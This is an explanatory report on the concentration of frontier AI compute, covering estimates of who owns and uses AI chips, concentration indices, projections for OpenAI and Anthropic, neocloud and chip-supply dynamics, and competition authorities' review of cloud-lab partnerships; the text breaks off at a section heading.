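# Will frontier AI compute concentrate in a few hyperscalers and labs?

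## Who owns the world's AI compute, and who uses it?

AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known independent developers of AI models, owned almost none and rented nearly everything they used. Ownership and use can therefore concentrate at different speeds and in different companies. A developer with fewer chips may have the better product, so neither owning nor using compute amounts to power in the market for AI models.

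Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output fits a very large body of data. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Developers kept up mainly by building bigger machines, which now hold more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Epoch, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, is the source of most public numbers on who holds compute.

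A trained model uses chips every time it produces an answer, a stage called inference. Ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing per extra click, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that when customers use an AI model ten times as heavily, the provider pays roughly ten times as much. Developers must also often buy capacity before they know the demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that buying too much eats into a developer's margins, while buying too little loses it customers. Anthropic had bought too little by the spring of 2026, and its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

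Most AI chips come from Nvidia. Cloud companies buy them, install them in data centres and rent them out, and the frontier labs (the developers of the most capable models) are the largest renters. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. The suppliers also depend on the labs. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, and Nvidia told its shareholders that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies that company as very likely OpenAI. Google designs its own chips, runs a cloud and has a lab, Google DeepMind, but it also rents chips to Anthropic, DeepMind's rival.

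### How Epoch counts the chips

Chip makers do not publish a list of who bought what, so Epoch AI reconstructs one. It divides each maker's reported revenue by an estimated average price to get a number of chips, then allocates the chips to buyers. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to allocate, since neither company sold them on any scale until the end of 2025. Nvidia's are harder, because Nvidia says only that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to split that half, and for 2024 it assigns 21% of data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and 8% each to Amazon and Google. It checks these shares against the buyers' capital spending. Meta's spending rose so fast in 2025 that an 11% share looked too low, so Epoch raised it to about 13%.

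Large buyers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centres, here the five named above) make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, they can buy (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. With *h* at one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, they can buy 3% to 6% more chips per dollar.

Chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, or H100e. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100e because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. The conversion ignores memory and software. Epoch considers it most accurate for training, but it can be badly misleading for serving users. Li estimated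 in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

Epoch's count leaves out Nvidia's inventory, which stood at $21 billion at the end of 2025. After a sale, chips can sit with a server assembler for weeks or months before anyone switches them on. Epoch also assigns ownership informally. When a tech company shares a data centre with outside investors, Epoch counts it as the tech company's.

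### The owners

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the five hyperscalers' combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. An earlier Epoch estimate showed a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds, and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) still reported "more than 60%" in April 2026. The estimated share therefore depends on method by several percentage points, but both Epoch versions show it rising.

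Epoch has published no later share; it had not finished its figures for early 2026 when it made the estimate. One hint that the climb may have slowed is Nvidia's report that its data-centre sales to hyperscalers grew more slowly than those to other customers in the quarter to January 2026. The hyperscalers' share of that revenue fell to slightly over 50%.

Google holds about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total, and almost 4 million of that is its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together hold just over 5%. That share excludes compute they rent abroad and smuggled chips, which Epoch separately estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. Against a world total of about 20 million, adding the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to roughly 6.5% to 13%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart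 (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, based on customs records, 72% of compute since 2022 has landed in the United States and about 10% in China, though these records show where chips land rather than who owns them.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. The index is 10,000 if one company owns everything and 100 if a hundred companies own equal shares. With 20 million H100e as the total, Google's 25% contributes 625 points. Meta's 2.3 million (11.5%) adds 132, and CoreWeave and xAI, with about 4.3% and 2.8%, together add 26. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle hold 34.5%, the rest of the hyperscalers' 71%. An even split among those three would add 397, and the most uneven split that puts none of them ahead of Google (25%, 9.5% and 0%) would add 715. All other owners add perhaps 100 at most,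 even with China counted as one owner. The index is therefore between roughly 1,200 and 1,600.

The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission classify a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Ownership of AI chips falls below that line, but the comparison is only rough because chip ownership is not an antitrust market. Competition authorities define a market as the products a customer could switch to if a seller raised its price. Customers can't rent Meta's chips, because Meta has no cloud division. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and part of that runs Google's own models for business customers. The index also counts Nvidia chips and TPUs together, although a developer cannot always move its software from one to the other cheaply. An index for rented AI capacity could be well above or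 below the 1,600 for chip ownership.

### The users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much AI compute five labs had available in December 2025, whether they rented it or got it from a parent company.

| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
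| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence for these rows varies a good deal. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this into a chip count using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the first result. Anthropic's row rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor and so not a neutral source, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. The reported cloud bills suggest a wider gap between the two companies, with Anthropic spending $6.8 billion in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent. Cheaper chips or a late surge in capacity could explain why the two measures differ.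 For DeepMind and Meta's lab, Epoch has to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier models, advertising systems and (at Google) cloud customers.

The five medians add up to 6.13 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the five labs' share of global compute at "less than half", but whether that holds depends on how long chips take to go from sale to operation. Makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and the labs used 31% of that total, but some of those chips were not yet running. If chips start running one quarter after their sale, about 16 million H100e were in operation and the labs' share was 38%. If the delay is two quarters, only 12 million were in operation and the share was 51%.

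CoreWeave's experience supports the shorter delay. It reported about three months from delivery to revenue in early 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of the year. But Nvidia often books a sale when the chips reach a server assembler, before any cloud company has them, which points to a longer delay. The labs' share is more likely to be under half than over it, but this is uncertain. If every lab were at the top of its range, which is unlikely, together they would have passed half even with 16 million chips running.

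The remaining AI compute goes to smaller model developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), image and video generation, scientific work, and the systems that rank posts and advertisements. Epoch has no full breakdown.

### Could two labs end up with most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch's estimate. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock tripled. Epoch's projection assumes this difference in growth rates continues for both labs. If their combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it would be 20% × (4/3)^*t* after *t* years. It would double to about 41% in two and a half years and reach 84% in five, which Epoch rounds to about 80%.

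Epoch calls this a naïve illustration, and the trend couldn't last long, since the labs' share would pass 100% during the sixth year. Well before that, the labs would have taken over all the chips they could from others, and their compute could then grow no faster than chip production allowed. To keep quadrupling the labs' compute at that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already near $1 trillion. The hyperscalers have been raising theirs by about 70% a year. The labs' growth could also stall sooner if revenue stopped paying for the chips. That has not happened so far. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, up from about $9 billion at the start of the year.

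Later figures fit the direction of the projection. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with OpenAI's growing threefold a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, also by Josh You, reports that the compute chip makers sell each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. However, rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so part of the extra spending went to higher prices rather than more compute.

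Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable compute much sooner, by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He forecasts that the two labs will take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. The new chips would have three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation, so in his view that half would outweigh everything installed before. But whoever takes the other half gets the new chips too, so taking half of the additions can only move the two labs' share towards half. For a majority, they would need more than half of what comes online in 2028, which is possible but is a further assumption.

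### New landlords

If a few hyperscalers own the data centers, a lab's best protection is being able to choose among suppliers, and labs have had more choice since 2025. OpenAI, whose early terms with Microsoft were exclusive, signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier.

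CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. It grew from 53,000 chips at the end of 2023 to about half a million two years later. Including chips awaiting installation, that was roughly 850,000 H100 equivalents. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined, but it has only about a sixth as much AI compute as Google.

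Staying independent is also expensive. CoreWeave took in $5.1 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $30 billion to $35 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, roughly six to seven times as much, so most of the money has to come from outside the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of one gigawatt at up to $50 billion. Neocloud executives on a panel convened by The Information discussed how to raise such sums, with capital rather than chips as the main bottleneck. CoreWeave adds another owner of AI compute but few new users. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all rent from it, and Microsoft rents from neoclouds to re-let the capacity to its own customers.

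SpaceX's AI arm, formerly the independent company xAI, was the only frontier lab outside the big tech companies that owned most of its chips. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than double Anthropic's entire cloud bill for 2025. Google also rents from SpaceX. These deals left ownership of the chips unchanged but moved their use from the smallest of the five labs to a larger one.

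Anthropic has also sought chips of its own, ordering $21 billion of TPUv7s from Broadcom, Google's partner in designing and supplying them. Broadcom aimed to deliver a gigawatt in 2026, or about 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, that is 1.4 million H100e, more than everything Anthropic used at the end of 2025. In April, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own these chips, but its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a lease. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy the TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest protected slice pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection.

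The buildings have a similar arrangement. Five developments have borrowed about $15.2 billion to provide 1.43 gigawatts. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the space for Anthropic, and Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent. Anthropic therefore gets capacity outside the hyperscalers' own data centres, but it uses chips that Google designed and buildings that lenders financed partly on Google's credit. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, wrote that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers". The labs do rent capacity on that scale, but so far they own little of it.

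### Nvidia's hand in the distribution

Chip supply is far more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the five main designers, according to a ranking on the data site Voronoi. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD, Amazon and Huawei with 132,000 to 226,000 each. The concentration index, which was 1,200 to 1,600 for chip owners, is about 4,800 for these suppliers. Even that understates the concentration outside buyers faced, because in 2025 they could rent Google's and Amazon's chips but not buy them. Nvidia's share among the three companies that sold chips to outsiders was 89%.

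When chips are scarce, Nvidia's choice of customers affects who owns compute. Outsiders mostly have to infer those choices from their results. Hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for servers and may get new chips early, though at least some neoclouds also get them early. About 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its name for projects supported by governments outside the US. Nvidia also invests directly in neoclouds because, according to Epoch, it does not want a few powerful buyers to dominate the market for its chips. Nvidia, which has most of the chip market, is therefore one of the stronger forces against concentration among its customers, as long as this serves its interests. In November 2025 it also said it would invest up to $10 billion in an AI lab, Anthropic, which in the same announcement committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft cloud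 services that run on Nvidia chips.

Google's TPU is the main threat to Nvidia's position. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total and up from 976,000 in late 2025. If the whole market kept growing 2.5-fold a year, total shipments that quarter were about 9 million H100e and the TPU's share was 22%, almost the same as in late 2025. Amazon's Trainium has a smaller share, and its largest outside user by far is Anthropic. Both chips give labs an alternative to Nvidia, but Google and Amazon are already among the four largest owners of compute.

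## What drives compute towards a few companies, and what spreads it out?

Chips are the largest cost of making a foundation model (a large general model that developers can adapt to many tasks), so the economics of these models largely determine who buys and rents compute. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the main economic reasons to expect only a few companies to survive, as well as considerable evidence against this.

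### Why size pays

A developer pays for a model's main training once, however many customers it later gets. The compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Adapting a model to a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost, and after that the developer pays only to run it. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of GPT-4o output, which was close to what the output cost OpenAI to produce.

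For example, if a model costs $130 million to train and $10 per million tokens to run, a lab that sells 10 trillion tokens has to charge $23 per million to break even, including $13 to recover the training cost. A rival with the same costs that sells ten times as many tokens has to recover only $1.30 of training cost per million, so it can break even at $11.30, about half the price. Economists call this an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can check code, edit text and plan holidays.

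Running costs matter more today than this argument suggests. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026, so about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue went on delivering the service. A larger seller has much less of an advantage in these costs than in training and research, which the other 44 cents have to cover.

Companies with the most compute also have an advantage in hiring and data. Researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious work, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away. Big technology companies own data that others can't collect, and by 2024 about 79% of US news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-gathering software.

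The fixed cost keeps rising. Korinek and Vipra cite 3.09-fold annual growth in spending on compute for frontier models. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, extrapolates to $10 billion per model in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2030. Starting from Gemini Ultra's $130 million, the same growth rate gives $3.8 billion and about $350 billion for those years, so the $1 trillion estimate depends heavily on the starting point. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth to slow eventually, since no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever.

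### How many labs can the market support?

Rising costs reduce the number of labs only if profits grow more slowly than costs. Suppose every lab must spend *F* a year on a competitive model, and the whole market earns *P* a year in profit before that expense. Then at most *P*/*F* labs can cover the expense. The table uses invented figures in which a frontier model costs $1 billion at the start and the cost triples each year.

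| Year | Cost of one model | Pool doubles yearly | Labs supported | Pool quadruples yearly | Labs supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1bn | $10bn | 10 | $10bn | 10 |
| 1 | $3bn | $20bn | 6 | $40bn | 13 |
| 2 | $9bn | $40bn | 4 | $160bn | 17 |
| 3 | $27bn | $80bn | 2 | $640bn | 23 |
| 4 | $81bn | $160bn | 1 | $2,560bn | 31 |

Korinek and Vipra thought it was unclear which would grow faster. The journal version of their paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), adds "natural monopolies" to its summary of what the economies of scale may lead to.

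The number of labs in the table is a maximum, because hard price competition shrinks the pool and a leader that takes half of it leaves less for everyone else. Treating *F* as given is a deeper problem. Frontier AI looks a lot like the markets the economist John Sutton described in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), where companies compete by spending on quality. He argued that when such a market grows, companies spend more, and the number of companies may not rise at all.

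In 2024, the market for frontier AI models did not look like a natural monopoly. GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, and OpenAI's best model had only a 55% chance of beating Google's in a head-to-head vote. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

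Some of that evidence is now weaker. xAI showed that money could buy a place at the frontier, but by 2026 its new parent, SpaceX, was renting xAI's first big data centre to Anthropic. A 44% gross margin also means prices are well above cost.

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence that the pool of money for compute can grow faster than the cost of compute. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue rose sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026. Its revenue was more than 140% higher in the second quarter than in the first, while Epoch AI, citing press reports, expected its compute spending to double over the same period, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $40 billion, though the two companies may count revenue differently. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*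 (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by November, and that the company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

But an incumbent collected that money. A growing pool of money makes room for a new lab only if it can win customers and find chips, and the incumbents have reserved many chips. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, more than 16 times its revenue for the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

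### Tipping, feedback and integration

Many digital platform markets began with many loss-making competitors and ended with one or two winners, a process known as tipping. Korinek and Vipra ask which of the forces behind tipping apply to AI. Economies of scale and scope clearly do, and so does inertia, because people tend to stay with the chatbot they know. Network effects are weak, since a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. User data helps improve models but is not the main source of their quality. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that user data can even favour a lagging company if extra data loses its value quickly enough.

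AI development also favours the leader because labs use their models to write code and do research. The lab with the best model can therefore build the next one faster. In 2024, Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader's advantage grows with each model. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its developer outpaces all competitors. But rivals can rent the leader's released models, so the leader gains this advantage only to the extent that its internal models are better than the ones it sells.

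Vertical integration, in which one company controls successive stages of production, can also concentrate compute in fewer companies, but it has benefits. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in 2024, according to Markus' Academy, so its chips sold for four times what they cost to make. The cloud company and the lab add their own margins. A company that makes its own chips and models can avoid some of these margins and charge customers less, as Google can with its TPUs (although it still pays Broadcom). It also does not have to worry that a supplier will raise prices once the company has built everything around that supplier's product.

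An integrated company could deny its rivals chips, data or customers. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models. They warned that it could use this position to "strangle OpenAI". That risk has fallen now that OpenAI rents from several cloud providers. Labs can similarly disadvantage customers who compete with them. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with start-ups that build on their models. They call for a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality.

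Korinek and Vipra's remedies include shared training data, common interfaces that make switching easier, disclosure of research results, and stronger powers to block acquisitions before they happen. If models become as essential as electricity, they suggest non-discrimination rules like those for public utilities. These measures would help newcomers with almost every obstacle except the cost of chips.

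### Cheaper training

The Chinese lab DeepSeek seemed to have found a way to train models at much lower cost. Its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 put the training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

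The $5.6 million in DeepSeek's report covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It was based on hourly rent, so it doesn't show the up-front cost of a cluster of 2,048 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent around $1.6 billion on servers in all.

Existing trends also pointed to a large fall in cost. Korinek said in a talk that training methods improve 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI says that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by a factor of 3.25 a year, which would have brought a $130 million model of 2023 down to $40 million a year later. DeepSeek's cost was much lower than that, even allowing for the different ways of counting. But the trend matters more for concentration than this one case, because it makes last year's frontier cheap to reach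 while the cost of reaching the current frontier keeps rising.

Hyperscalers did not buy fewer chips in response, and their capital spending kept growing through 2025. For 2026, the five planned to spend $660 billion to $700 billion, up from $162 billion in 2022, according to the newsletter apersai. A company that learns to train more cheaply can train more models or use the spare chips to serve customers, and demand has so far been strong enough to use the freed capacity.

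### Open-weight models

In May 2023, SemiAnalysis published a Google engineer's memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" (a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors). Outsiders had got hold of Meta's LLaMA model, and the engineer complained that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The engineer predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

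Open-weight models have indeed stayed close. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that models like DeepSeek's were not too far behind in quality, and thought demand for them might also be surging. The prediction about customers has held up less well. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew ninefold between the start of 2026 and November, so some customers will evidently pay a lot for even a modest lead in quality, probably most of all in coding.

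Open weights have a limited effect on how chips are distributed. Somebody has to pay to train the models, and some of the companies that give them away already own enormous amounts of compute. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising, and its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Anyone who downloads a model also needs chips to run it. They can rent them from any cloud, which spreads use and limits what labs can charge, but the cloud may well belong to a hyperscaler.

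### Training over the internet

Developers would not need a giant data centre if they could train a large model on chips scattered around the world, but limited bandwidth makes this difficult. In ordinary training, the chips exchange their corrections to the model after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at four bytes each, these corrections total 40 gigabytes. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second can send them in 0.8 seconds, while an internet connection of 100 megabits a second takes 53 minutes.

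Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, lets each site train alone for many steps before sharing anything. The company Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, across three continents with 400 times less traffic. On the slow connection above, that reduction would cut the delay to an average of 8 seconds per step. For a model with a trillion parameters, the average delay would still be 13 minutes per step, and each site would need enough chips to hold the entire model.

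Models trained over the internet still use far less compute than frontier models. Covenant-72B, one of the largest, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives a rough estimate of its training compute, 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Meta reported about 80 times as much, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. If the compute used in frontier runs kept growing 4.1-fold a year after that, runs in mid-2026 used more than a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B.

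Internet training started from almost nothing and has plenty of room to grow. But the same methods also help the largest owners of compute link their own data centres, and they have far better cables between their sites than volunteers do. Google was already linking its data centres when it trained its first Gemini models.

### Public and sovereign compute

Governments have also bought chips or paid for access to them. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each about equal to one H100 in computing power. Jupiter, a European machine in Germany, has about 24,000. India's programme offered researchers and start-ups some 38,000 chips of various types in 2025, mostly by subsidising private clouds. If each chip counts as one H100, the total is about 67,000, or 1.3% of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025.

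In 2025, the European Commission announced a bigger plan for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, all five would provide the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, a quarter of what Google held at the end of 2025.

Public supercomputers can be useful without matching Google's computing power. Isambard-AI could in principle repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about three weeks, if it did nothing else and ran as efficiently. Public machines could also keep some researchers at universities. Korinek and Vipra report that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, and they recommend more public funding for university research partly for this reason. Such funding would widen access to AI research but wouldn't much change who can train a frontier model.

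State-backed commercial projects, the main part of Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales, are larger. But the new owners do not always use the compute themselves. For example, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate.

### A lasting advantage or a bubble?

The strongest force towards concentration may be the ability to keep spending. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, argues that cloud owners can absorb years of losses and profit from every developer's need for more compute. On this view, it hardly matters to Amazon or Microsoft which lab wins, as long as the winner rents compute from them.

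Others think the money is being wasted. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) argued that marketing had vastly exaggerated what AI could do, a judgement that looks weaker after the revenue growth of 2026. The economist Storm raises a concern that is likely to last longer, that companies are borrowing to buy chips that may be economically obsolete within two or three years. The owner of $100 billion of chips has to earn back $20 billion a year if they last five years, but $40 billion a year if they last two and a half. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of about $105 billion, less than a sixth of what the five hyperscalers planned to spend that year, although the hyperscalers also have other AI income.

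The short life of chips also makes a permanent lead for today's owners less likely. If a stock of chips is worth little in three years, the advantage goes to whoever can afford to replace it, so the boom's financing matters. Investors were long reassured that big technology companies paid for much of the boom out of profits, according to Fortune (2026), which compares it with the railroad boom of the 1870s. But by May 2026, capital spending was consuming most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, according to Epoch AI. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) finds that the boom could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with a growing part of it financed by debt that masks the risk. Railroad spending peaked at nearly 5% of GDP.

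Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks a crash could increase concentration. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he warns that a railroad-style bust could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railroads did consolidate after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of US mileage, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

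Busts can also bring in new owners. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares AI with the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s and expects that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. The economist Brad DeLong thinks the leftover chips would still be good for large-scale data analysis. But fibre and railroad track stay useful for decades. If Storm is right about chips, the buyers would mainly get buildings and power connections, and would need a lot more money to fill the buildings with new chips.

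Wheeler's outcome seems more likely for the frontier, because a fall in demand would most threaten companies that depend on outside money. CoreWeave has to raise most of what it spends, and Anthropic has committed to spend far more on compute than it has earned so far. The hyperscalers would suffer too, but they have income from other businesses. If Anthropic could not pay, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be obvious buyers, since they are its largest suppliers and already resell its models. US merger law can permit an otherwise unlawful takeover when the target is about to fail and no buyer less harmful to competition is available.

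## Have competition authorities found the cloud and lab partnerships harmful?

Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI. Competition authorities in the US, Britain and the EU have asked whether these ties let the cloud companies control the labs or weaken their rivals. They described several ways this could happen, but none ruled that it had. Most of their merger inquiries considered only whether merger law applied, so the lack of a harm ruling is weak evidence that the partnerships are harmless.

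### What the contracts contain

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the contracts and lists the publicly reported sums.

| Partnership | Investment | Lab's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
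|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75bn | "billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8bn | at least $4bn |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55bn | at least $3bn |

In return for their investments, the cloud companies received equity and a share of the labs' revenue. Amazon's and Google's equity reportedly had no voting rights. Some contracts gave the investor a right to advise the lab or to learn of important decisions in advance. At least one contract barred the lab from releasing a model through its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud, so the lab could not win customers with an earlier or better version.

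The FTC's staff called the labs' promised cloud spending "circular". Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, the lab spends all of it on that company's cloud, and the cloud earns a gross margin of 40% (an invented figure). Serving the lab costs the cloud company $2.4 billion, which is all it ends up paying for $4 billion of shares. An investor without a cloud would pay the full $4 billion. One cloud company also noted that it could resell the chips or use them itself if its lab ran out of money. At least one cloud company said publicly that separate teams had negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but a large cloud commitment came first in one internal list of reasons for a partnership.

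The staff's first concern was access to compute and talent. A cloud company that owns part of a lab has a reason to favour that lab over other customers when chips are scarce. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. This shows there was a shortage, but not that the partner lab caused it, and the staff did not know whether the shortage had lasted. The companies argue that few others could supply the money and chips the labs needed, and the documents do show that some labs got much larger discounts than those advertised.

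A second concern was that the labs could not easily leave their cloud partners. They had made spending commitments, and software written for one company's chips may need rewriting for another's. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in July 2019, and its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. Anthropic has responded that its investors do not limit its freedom to work with others. It did use both Amazon and Google, and it and OpenAI have since signed with more suppliers. But the spending commitments have also grown, to at least $269 billion in Anthropic's case.

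The staff also worried about what the cloud companies learned, since all three build models that may compete with their partners'. One received weekly revenue figures from its partner, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Some sharing is useful because a lab can help a cloud company design better chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that joint work on a Microsoft chip would make OpenAI's models cheaper for customers, which is a better reason to share chip designs than to share sales figures.

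The staff did not analyse the effects on competition or find that anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025) voted to publish their work but, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the chapter on these concerns as speculation. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and advised readers to skip the chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism". His objection applies to the staff's predictions, not to their description of the contract terms, and he thought the company documents added valuable insights.

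### Why the UK could not review Microsoft and OpenAI

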